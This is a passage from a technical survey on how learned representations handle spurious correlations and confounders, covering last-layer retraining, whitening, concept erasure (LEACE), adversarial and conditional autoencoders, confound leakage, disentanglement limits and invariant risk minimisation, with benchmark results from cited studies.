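The usual benchmarks are two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the two mismatched combinations have only 184 and 56 images. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1% of the images show blond men. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and confounder. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on these four groups.

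In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally, then replaced the final linear layer with a new one fitted on held-out images, with equal numbers from every group. They compared this with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and requires a group label for every training image.

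| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining one linear layer did about as well as Group DRO. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the confounder helps prediction.

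The features must therefore have contained the signal. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when the backgrounds were grey.

This is weaker evidence than it seems about what networks learn from confounded data, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

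A test without this head start used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture always determined the class, and the digit matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. When the digit always matched, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still recovered the harder feature well when the bottom picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched in 95% or 99% of images, retraining recovered the harder feature almost fully for all three kinds of picture. This fits the XOR result, because the networks left the harder feature largely unlearned only when the shortcut was perfect and the feature was much harder to learn.

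Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether methods designed for robustness produce better features or only a better last layer. In their runs on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and Group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. The two networks also scored similarly on the other datasets after retraining, so Group DRO's advantage came almost entirely from how it weighted the features. The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. A large ConvNeXt network with a retrained last layer reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

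Reweighting can help only to a limited extent when the encoder stores the confounder more fully than the signal. A network trained on ImageNet usually classifies objects by texture. When shape and texture disagreed, Kirichenko and colleagues' network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on those images reached 81.4%.

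### When nobody has labelled the groups

Last-layer retraining needs held-out images with known groups. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that doesn't need them. They started from the reason a linear model overweights the confounder.

Developers usually add a penalty on the squared weights to prevent overfitting. This penalty favors directions of the latent with high variance, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect on the prediction. To change the prediction by a typical amount b, a model needs a weight of b on S but only b/3 on 3C, so the penalty is b² for the signal and b²/9 for the confounder. In general, the penalty is b²/λₖ for a direction with variance λₖ. Holstege and colleagues show that the same preference appears without a penalty when a linear model can separate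 the classes perfectly, because gradient descent then approaches the separating model with the smallest weights. This preference may partly explain why pathology encoders whose distances depended more on the hospital lost more accuracy downstream.

Whitening removes the preference by rotating and rescaling the latents so that all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA. Rescaling each entry separately, which leaves the entries correlated, was 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds.

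Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. The confounder there is the presence of words such as "never", which may not correspond to a high-variance direction. Whitening also cannot help when the downstream model relies on the confounder because it improves the fit to the training data. In the numerical example, unpenalised least squares makes the same predictions before and after whitening.

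Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that protecting only the groups researchers know about can hurt a group they leave out. They proved that in any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or Group DRO has an optimal solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

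Their own method, MARLA, finds held-out examples for which a trained classifier gives the correct class a low probability. It identifies the few directions along which the latents of these examples vary most, then corrects the classifier's output along only those directions. On intensive-care records, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points from 72.1% without any group labels. On a registry of heart patients, the gain was only 0.9 points. Like retraining and whitening, MARLA works on finished latents, so it cannot restore a signal the encoder has dropped.

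### What carries over to encoders trained without labels

Most of the encoders in these experiments learned from labels. When the encoder is unsupervised, the downstream model still learns from labels, so it can still overweight the confounder. But the encoder is trained without the outcome, so the confounder's ability to predict the outcome cannot keep the encoder from learning the signal, as it does in the XOR proof. Whether the encoder stores the signal depends on other factors, such as the signal's variance or its usefulness for matching views.

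Shi, Torr and colleagues tested this directly in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022). They trained autoencoders, three self-supervised encoders (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and a network trained with labels on images in which an easy feature was perfectly correlated with a harder one. For each encoder, they fitted one linear classifier on the original images and another on a sample of images from the new setting.

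The table gives average accuracy in the new setting before and after this retraining. The first task was to classify a photograph joined to a handwritten digit, and the second was to name the shape of a coloured figure. The third was to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital, after training on data in which the hospital determined the label.

| Harder feature | Autoencoders | Self-supervised | Trained with labels | Guessing |
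|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 50.6% to 79.9% | 51.3% to 86.1% | 50.7% to 51.5% | 50% |
| Shape | 33.4% to 52.5% | 33.4% to 82.7% | 33.3% to 44.0% | 33% |
| Tumour | 65.1% to 83.1% | 76.8% to 80.9% | 67.5% to 73.4% | 50% |

In the first two tasks, every classifier performed at chance before retraining because it had learned to use the digit or the colour. Retraining showed that the label-trained network had barely stored the photograph, whereas the unsupervised encoders had stored it but the classifiers first trained on them had not used it.

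The autoencoders did poorly on shape because reconstruction had not favoured the details that distinguish the shapes, as the linear theory predicts for weak features. The correlation between shape and colour was not the cause, since accuracy on shape stayed near 50% even when the two were unrelated in the training images.

Unsupervised training was not always better. When the task was to identify land use from satellite images of different regions, the label-trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% after retraining, compared with 29.6% for the self-supervised encoders and 22.8% for the autoencoders. When Shi and colleagues made the region predict the label perfectly in training, the label-trained network's accuracy fell to 25.7%, while that of the self-supervised encoders fell only to 26.9%. The tumour results also varied considerably between runs.

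The layout of the images probably explains why SimCLR reached 85.8% on the photographs in Shi and colleagues' test but failed to encode them in Zhang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues put the digit and the photograph in separate channels of one image, so every crop contained both. Shi and colleagues put them in separate parts of the image, so a crop could cut off the digit and leave the encoder with only the photograph to match. A trace that survives cropping is more dangerous. In *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), a random patch covering a ninth of each image, always in the top left corner, made SimCLR's training loss level off quickly and its features much less useful.

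### Newer self-supervised encoders

Labelled pretraining did best overall on the standard benchmarks, but self-supervised pretraining came close. Izmailov and colleagues compared them by starting the same network design from labelled pretraining, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins, then training it on each benchmark and refitting the last layer.

More recent results favour DINOv2. According to *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), a DINOv2 encoder with ordinary fine-tuning beat all earlier robustness methods on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a similar test, while a network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet did not. DINOv2 also learned from far more images, so the training method alone may not explain the difference.

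An encoder that does well on Waterbirds can still make these errors on other datasets. In the same study, a DINOv2 model classifying 200 bird species was 91.6% accurate on their usual backgrounds and 68.4% accurate on unfamiliar ones. On chest X-rays, its AUC was 0.906 on average but 0.406 for the worst group, which is worse than guessing.

Self-supervised training can also target a known confounder through the choice of views. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an encoder trained to match images that show the same bird against different generated backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% after Group DRO was applied to this encoder, compared with 89.6% when the researchers skipped the matching stage and trained directly on the same generated images.

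Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to which encoder will perform well on unfamiliar data. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares 15 encoders for images of blood cells. Their latents contained measurable information about the scanner, and their ranking on clean data was unstable. Their confidence scores also became unreliable on images from other sources.

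### When the encoder must keep the confounder

Everything so far applies when the aim is to predict an outcome. If the aim is instead to estimate how much a treatment changes the outcome, the error comes from losing the confounder.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe fracture. Surgeons operate on 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The operation adds 1 point to a recovery score, and a severe fracture subtracts 2. The combined effect on the score averages 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 among patients who had the operation and −0.4 among those who did not, so the operation appears harmful. Comparing patients with equally severe fractures gives the correct gain of 1 point. If only the X-ray shows the severity, this comparison requires a latent representation of the X-ray that contains the severity.

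Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, worked out when a latent can replace the image in such a comparison. With T = 1 for treated patients, T = 0 for the others, and W for an image taken before treatment, the average treatment effect is

ATE = E[ E[Y | T = 1, W] − E[Y | T = 0, W] ]

The weakest sufficient condition is that averaging over the latent gives the same expected outcome under each treatment as averaging over the image. The latent can omit any information that does not affect this average. In the numerical example, if C influenced who received treatment and S did not, the one-number latent 3C would be enough, even though it was useless for predicting Y in the new setting.

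The latent must also not reveal the treatment itself, because the theory requires every patient to have some chance of receiving either treatment, given the latent. An X-ray taken after doctors had inserted a chest drain would violate this requirement, because no untreated patient would have a comparable image.

Even a latent that contains the confounder can lead to a wrong estimate. As with linear autoencoders, training does not determine what each entry represents, so the confounder may be spread over all of them. If it is, the lasso is poorly suited to the latent, because this regression method pushes most weights to zero when many are needed. Random forests have a similar problem because they split the data on one entry at a time.

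Schulte and colleagues tested this on 50,000 film reviews, encoded by the language model BERT, and 5,863 chest X-rays of children, encoded by a network trained on public X-ray collections. They simulated treatments and outcomes that both depended on a label (sentiment for the reviews, pneumonia for the X-rays). Ignoring the latent representation gave a strongly biased estimate of the treatment's effect. They also used double machine learning, which fits one model for the outcome and another for the chance of treatment, and combines them so that moderate errors in each largely cancel. The estimates were still biased when these models were lasso or random forests, but were close to the true effect with ordinary linear models that used every entry of the representation.

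Neural networks worked best when the simulated confounder was a complicated function of the X-ray latents. In a test with only 500 X-rays, the pretrained encoder gave unbiased estimates, while networks trained from scratch did not.

These tests used confounders that the encoders were likely to have stored. BERT learns from unlabelled text, and sentiment affects much of a review's wording. Pneumonia is a standard target for X-ray models. But a short latent might not retain a small fracture, and the estimate would then be biased without the downstream model's fit revealing it. Deliberately deleting severity from the latent would have the same effect, so whether to remove a confounder depends on which question the latent will be used to answer.

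## Removing a confounder that has been measured

Developers can try to remove a confounder if it has been recorded for every training example and they want to make predictions in places where it works differently. They can correct the data before training, change how the encoder is trained, or edit the latents of a trained encoder. Some methods need the confounder's value only during training, while others also need it for every new patient.

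### Correcting the data first

The simplest correction uses regression. For each input feature xⱼ, a linear model predicts the feature from the confounder, and the encoder trains on what is left over:

xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼC)

The coefficients aⱼ and bⱼ minimise the squared error, so these residuals are uncorrelated with C in the training set. If C is a category such as the hospital, the method subtracts each hospital's average. In the numerical example, S and C are independent, so regression leaves S unchanged and reduces 3C to zero.

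ComBat also corrects each feature's spread. Cavinato, Massi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal* that ComBat assumes normally distributed errors and removes one confounder at a time.

One study compared ComBat with an autoencoder trained to hide two confounders at once, hospital and scanner, using 2,134 lesions from Hodgkin lymphoma patients at two hospitals. From the original measurements, logistic regression identified the hospital for 85.6% of lesions and the scanner for 86.2%. ComBat reduced these figures to 62.2% and 29.7%, and the autoencoder reduced them to 62.5% and 33.1%. One hospital supplied 63% of the lesions, so after either method, logistic regression identified the hospital no better than always guessing that one. The autoencoder's latents still predicted patients' responses to chemotherapy better. Two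 methods can therefore remove a confounder equally well by this test and still differ in how much useful signal they keep.

### Training the encoder to hide the confounder

The autoencoder in that study used adversarial training, as AD-AE did, with a second network (the adversary) that learns to predict the confounder from the latent. The encoder e and decoder d meanwhile minimise

E‖x − d(e(x))‖² − λ × (the adversary's prediction loss)

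The second term rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts badly. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy can fall to achieve this. Developers discard the adversary after training, and the encoder can then process new data without a record of the confounder.

In the numerical example, the latent holds one number. Storing 3C gives a reconstruction error of 1, and storing S gives 9. A linear adversary that minimises squared error has a loss of 0 when the latent stores 3C and 1 when it stores S. The encoder minimises the reconstruction error minus λ times the adversary's loss, which is 1 for 3C and 9 − λ for S, so it switches to the signal only when the weight λ exceeds 8. A stronger confounder would require a larger weight.

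A dependence penalty replaces the adversary with a formula, such as λ times the sum of the squared correlations between C and each latent entry. In the example, the penalty has the same threshold of 8. It is easier to train because there is no second network to keep updating as the encoder changes, but correlation measures only linear relations. If C is symmetric around zero, C² is uncorrelated with C, so an entry containing C² would not be penalised, even though it reveals how far C is from zero. Penalising mutual information would solve this, but developers have to estimate it from a limited sample.

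### Giving the confounder to the decoder

A conditional autoencoder passes the confounder directly to the decoder and minimises

E‖x − d(e(x), C)‖²

The reconstruction can now be accurate without the latent carrying C. In the example, a one-number latent equal to S now gives an error of 0, while one equal to 3C still gives an error of 1. The encoder therefore learns the signal, with no weight to tune.

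The encoder can still store some of the confounder. A latent equal to S + C also gives zero error, because the decoder can subtract C. A VAE discourages this, since its penalty is larger for storing S + C than for storing S at the same precision. Another option is to add an adversary.

Dimitrieva, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles*, did both in a method called MOBER. They trained it on gene expression from 932 cancer cell lines, 434 human tumours grown in animals and 11,159 tumours from patients. The decoder receives a label for the data source, so changing the label turns a cell line's profile into an estimate of how it would look as a patient's tumour. ComBat left the sources strongly separated, while MOBER largely mixed them and kept most cancer types apart. Models that predict how readily a cancer spreads also separated patients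 by survival better when trained on the converted cell lines than on the original profiles.

The conversion changes more than laboratory artefacts. In breast cancer, it mostly raised the activity of genes from connective tissue, which surrounds tumours in patients but is missing from cell lines. "Source" therefore includes real biology that someone studying that tissue would not want to remove.

### A comparison on artificially confounded data

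*Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping* (Li, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on data where the confounder was known exactly. The researchers took gene expression and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) from 2,547 patients with six types of cancer, and kept 4,000 features. They assigned each patient a random confounder value and altered the features accordingly. One confounder had a linear effect and another a squared effect. A third was a category with six classes, each of which shifted its patients' features in a different direction, by an amount that varied from patient to patient.

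Li and colleagues clustered the patients using each method's representation. They scored the clusters by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match a set of labels exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The first four columns show agreement with cancer type, where higher is better. The last column shows agreement with the categorical confounder when that was the only confounder, where lower is better.

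| Method | Linear | Squared | Categorical | All three | Match with categorical confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression residuals, then PCA | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| VAE without correction | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| VAE, correlated entries deleted | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| VAE with correlation penalty | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| VAE with adversary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
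| Conditional VAE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The conditional VAE did best throughout and came close to the 0.73 that an ordinary VAE reached on the data before the confounders were added. Regression did almost as well on the linear confounder, which fits its assumptions. It did badly on the categorical one, probably because subtracting an average can't undo a shift that differs between patients. The correlation penalty hid the categorical confounder completely but also lost much of the cancer signal.

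The adversary did worse than no correction on the categorical confounder, both in recovering the cancer types and in hiding the confounder. Li and colleagues blame the difficulty of tuning adversarial training. The scores varied widely between the 50 training runs, and AD-AE's good results on breast cancer show that the approach can work.

The comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is removing a confounder that is related to cancer type. Its confounders were random, so a perfect method could have removed them without losing any signal. They were also added to the features, and a decoder that receives the confounder can easily reproduce that addition. The best conditional VAE used the confounder in both its encoder and its decoder, so it would need a recorded value for every new patient.

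### Erasing the confounder from a finished latent

The methods so far require training an encoder. A hospital that receives a trained encoder can instead edit its latents, as the linear repair layer did for camera and compression traces. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which computes the edit with a formula instead of iterative training.

For a single confounder, the method works in two steps. It finds the best linear guess ĉ(z) of the confounder from the latent z. It then regresses every latent entry on that guess and keeps the residuals:

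r(z) = z − b(ĉ(z) − E[ĉ(z)])

Here b contains one regression slope for each entry. The result has zero covariance with C on the data used to fit the formula. Among all linear edits that achieve this, including those that add a constant, LEACE changes the latents least in mean squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues proved that zero covariance between the latent and a categorical confounder is equivalent to every category having the same average latent. It is also equivalent to no linear classifier predicting the category better than a constant guess. This is because a linear model's average output for a category depends only on that category's average latent. If those averages are equal, the model's outputs can vary, but their average is the same for every category. A nonlinear classifier can still use other differences between categories, such as a difference in spread.

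Erasure methods before LEACE often removed far more than necessary. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT's latents, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an earlier method removed 360 and still left some of the information.

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT latents of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited latents, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure had removed the overall difference between men and women in the latents, but left differences within professions that the refitted classifier could use.

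### What removal costs

In the numerical example, removing C leaves S intact, and a downstream model given only S has an R² of 0.61 in training and 1 in use.

Suppose the wanted signal S and the confounder C each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, for instance because one hospital treats sicker patients. The best linear guess of S from C is 0.8C, and linear erasure of C removes that part of S too. The remainder, S − 0.8C, has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so erasure removes 64% of the variance of S.

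In this case, the damage from erasure exactly cancels the benefit. A downstream model trained on the full latent predicts S + 0.8C, while one trained on the erased latent predicts S − 0.8C. When the true outcome is S, both have a mean squared error of 0.64 and an R² of 0.36. In general, if g is the confounder's effect on the outcome in training and ρ is its correlation with the signal, the mean squared error is g² without erasure and ρ² with it. Erasure therefore helps only if g is larger in magnitude than ρ.

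In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much erasing the presence of a chest tube harmed pneumothorax detection on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They erased the tube for privacy, since it reveals past treatment, but the same edit might also remove the chest-tube shortcut.

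Erasure provably faces a conflict whenever the task and the confounder are associated. The covariance between the latent and the presence of a tube has two parts. The first comes from differences between images with the same diagnosis. The second arises because the two diagnoses have different average latents and different shares of images with tubes, and it can't be zero if a linear model is still to detect pneumothorax. LEACE makes the total covariance zero, so the first part must cancel the second. The latents of images with the same diagnosis therefore still differ according to whether the image shows a tube.

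He and colleagues therefore developed a variant that removes only the differences within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs for latents from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without labels. The "untreated" column compares images of pneumothorax without a tube to images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube. The "treated" column compares images of pneumothorax with a tube to that same group.

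| Latents | All pneumothorax | Untreated | Treated | Tube, within a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.949 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.614 | 0.771 |
| Variant within diagnoses | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.887 | 0.767 |

The first three columns use linear probes, and the last uses the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier. LEACE reversed the shortcut, making treated cases harder to recognise than untreated ones. The variant avoided most of this loss and hid the tube about as well as LEACE when the diagnosis was held fixed. But both edits made untreated cases harder to detect.

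A small neural network trained on the LEACE latents still detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.897, down from 0.918. Most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that linear models could not use.

Removing a confounder usually reduces accuracy less when the confounder is more weakly associated with the target. He et al. repeated the test with 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs, most of them weakly associated, and linear probes lost little accuracy. He et al.'s variant clearly outperformed LEACE only on the third of the pairs with the strongest associations.

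### Modelling the confounder instead

If removing C also removes part of S, an alternative is to let the downstream model use C openly and then discard its contribution. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argue for this approach from classical statistics. They assume that the expected outcome is a sum of one function of the image, f(X), and another of the confounder, h(C). They prove that a model trained on the image alone learns

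f(X) + E[h(C) | X]

The extra term is the confounder's average effect given the image, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

The bias can arise even from a latent that holds only S. If S has a correlation of 0.8 with the confounder C, the best linear guess of C from S is 0.8S, so the downstream model predicts S + 0.8 × 0.8S = 1.64S. Its R² in use is 0.59. Subtracting the part of the prediction that C explains gives 1.64(S − 0.8C). The result is uncorrelated with C, but S still has the wrong weight. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that removing the correlation between predictions and the confounder does not generally remove the bias.

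They refit the network's last layer with the confounder as an additional input. In the example, the model then learns S and 0.8C as separate terms, and dropping 0.8C leaves S, which predicts perfectly in use. On brain scans with deliberately introduced confounding, the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained on unconfounded data. Unlike the last-layer retraining used on Waterbirds, it does not need training data with balanced groups.

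The method needs the effects to be additive and some variation in the confounder C that the latent cannot reproduce. If the latent already contains 3C, we cannot tell from the data how much of the effect comes from the latent and how much from the added input. A large network can cause the same problem in a small sample if it happens to fit the confounder's values. Pfeuffer and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the encoder and the last layer on different halves of the data and penalising large weights.

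### A limit on accuracy when outcome rates differ

Perfect removal also limits how accurate a classifier can be. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, considered a yes-or-no outcome Y and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. If a classifier answers "yes" equally often in both groups, as it must when its latent reveals nothing about the group, its error rates satisfy

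error₀ + error₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

The proof starts from the fact that a group's error rate is at least the difference between its true share of "yes" outcomes and the share the classifier predicts. The predicted share is the same in both groups, so if the true shares are far apart, the classifier must make many errors in at least one group.

In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of patients at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH had pneumonia. If a classifier uses a latent representation with no information about the hospital, its error rates at the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 33%. Calling every patient healthy gives a total of 35.4%, so such a classifier could improve on that by at most 2.4 percentage points. In the cohort with 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the lower bound is zero.

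The theorem rules out a perfect classifier on data where the groups have different outcome rates. Confounders are usually removed to get good performance after they stop affecting the outcome, and the theorem does not rule that out. It also applies to yes-or-no answers, not rankings. A latent that reveals nothing about the hospital could still rank the patients within each hospital perfectly, and doctors could then choose a different threshold for each hospital. The theorem also does not show that partial removal must greatly reduce accuracy, because the minimum error falls as the difference between the groups' "yes" rates grows.

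Zhao and Gordon illustrated this with American census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income. Without an adversary, a network's "yes" rates for men and women differed by 0.189, and its two error rates added up to 0.275. An adversary with a weight of 5 reduced the difference to 0.032 and raised the sum only to 0.295. Increasing the weight to 50 reduced the difference only to 0.028 but raised the sum to 0.360.

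### A failing adversary does not prove removal

During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy can fall to the level of guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this means the information is gone. They trained an encoder to judge whether tweets were positive or negative while hiding each writer's race, which an earlier project had inferred from location and wording. The data contained equal numbers of each race in each class, so guessing gave 50%.

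After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its latents, with the same design and data as the adversary. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary, the figure had been 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only part of the information.

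A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. The encoder can defeat the current adversary by encoding the confounder differently instead of removing it. A classifier trained afterwards can still recover the confounder because the encoder is then fixed.

Stronger adversaries did not reliably solve the problem. A larger adversary did not help in this task, and raising the adversary's weight to 5 stopped the network from learning to judge the tweets at all. Five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the network again failed to learn the main task. Anyone who uses adversarial training should therefore test the finished latents with new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, which Tao and colleagues' brain-scan results showed are needed.

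### Regression can add information about the outcome

Correcting for a confounder can also make confounding worse. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that regression residuals can contain information about the confounder that the original features lacked. This can happen because the correction uses each person's confounder value to compute the corrected features.

A feature that is always 0 or 1 might average 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Subtracting each group's average turns every 0 into −0.50 in the first group and −0.52 in the second, and every 1 into 0.50 and 0.48. The feature's correlation with the group is now zero, but its exact value still identifies the group perfectly. A linear model can't use this information, but a decision tree can identify the group with a few thresholds.

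The key experiment used an extreme case in which the confounder was the outcome itself. Hamdan and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict which customers would open a bank deposit. Its AUC was 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after they had regressed the outcome out of every feature. To test whether the correction had uncovered a hidden signal, they shuffled each feature among the customers before correcting it, which destroyed any real relation to the outcome. The AUC was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the correction must have supplied the information about the outcome.

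In real data, regressing out a confounder can leak information about it into the features. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise ADHD from 6,016 measurements of speech from 126 people. The AUC was 0.71 on the original features and 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. Regressing out the depression score alone gave 0.91. It still gave 0.84 when they first shuffled the features, which breaks the features' link to ADHD. A clinic might have mistaken the model for an excellent test of ADHD when it was largely detecting depression.

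The leak in these features came from distributions that were far from normal, since subtracting a fitted line from skewed data can separate groups that previously overlapped. Rounding was not the cause, because the features were continuous. In simulations, the leak grew with the number of features, which is a concern for latents with hundreds of entries. The shuffling test can also miss a leak that depends on how the confounder and the original features vary together.

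*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports that removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores from speech. The researchers concluded that the correction had leaked information, but without a shuffling test, the improvement could also mean that the correction had revealed a real signal.

Methods that use the confounder's value for each new example, including regression, ComBat and conditional encoders that receive the confounder as an input, can add information about it. LEACE and adversarially trained encoders compute their output from the input alone, so they can fail to remove information about the confounder but cannot add any. In the X-ray study, He and colleagues used regression to remove the chest tube from the latents of three encoders. A nonlinear classifier then recognised the tube better among images with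 the same diagnosis, with an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited latents.

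## Keeping out a confounder that has not been measured

Regressing out, penalising or erasing a confounder requires a record of it. Without one, one hope is that the encoder will store each underlying factor in its own entry of the representation, so that users can later delete the entries they distrust. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this separation.

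### Why unlabelled data cannot separate the factors

The numerical example shows the problem if S and C are normally distributed. Define two mixtures:

U = (S + C)/√2

V = (S − C)/√2

U and V are also independent and normal with variance 1. We can say that S and C produced the input (S, 3C), or that U and V produced the input ((U + V)/√2, 3(U − V)/√2). These are the same inputs, so we can't tell from any amount of data which account is right. An encoder that gives S and C separate entries separates the true factors if the first account is right, but mixes them if the second is.

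The general proof extends this trick to independent factors with any continuous distribution:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a normal variable.
3. Rotate the result so that every new variable depends on every old one.
4. Undo the first two steps.

The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. A decoder that first reverses these steps produces the same distribution of inputs as the original decoder. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many combinations of factors and decoder produce this distribution.

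PCA returns S and 3C in the example, but only because it assumes that different factors act on the input at right angles. If U and V had been the true factors, PCA would have given the same answer and been wrong. Independent component analysis instead assumes that the factors are not normally distributed and combine linearly. It can separate them under those assumptions, but Locatello and colleagues note that this is generally not guaranteed when the factors combine nonlinearly.

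Encoders can still store S under the theorem. A latent made of U and V contains both S and C in full, and a linear downstream model with suitable labels can recover either. But no method is guaranteed to produce an entry that holds S and none of C. Even if a method happened to separate them, the user would not know which entry to delete, because the inputs do not show which factor's relation to the outcome will change.

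The formal result covers independent factors, as in the causal graph used here, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to correlated factors. It also concerns arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution.

To see how often that happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. When the researchers used the same score for both datasets, settings that had worked on one did at least as well as random settings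 on the other in 59.3% of trials.

Researchers are still looking for assumptions strong enough to replace labels. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) assumed that some factors cause others and that each effect equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. They proved that this prevents the encoder from nonlinearly distorting the scale of a factor caused by other factors. But they also proved that the encoder can mix factors, for example by storing the noise in place of the effect. Their method did well on simulated images. It offers little help here, because S and C do not cause each other and the first result covers only factors caused by other factors.

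### Relations that hold in several environments

A second source of information is a record of which environment each example came from. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, for instance at one hospital. Developers do not need to know what differs between environments.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains an encoder Φ and a predictor w to

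minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) stresses that a single predictor must be the best one for each environment separately. A low total loss across environments is therefore not enough to meet the condition.

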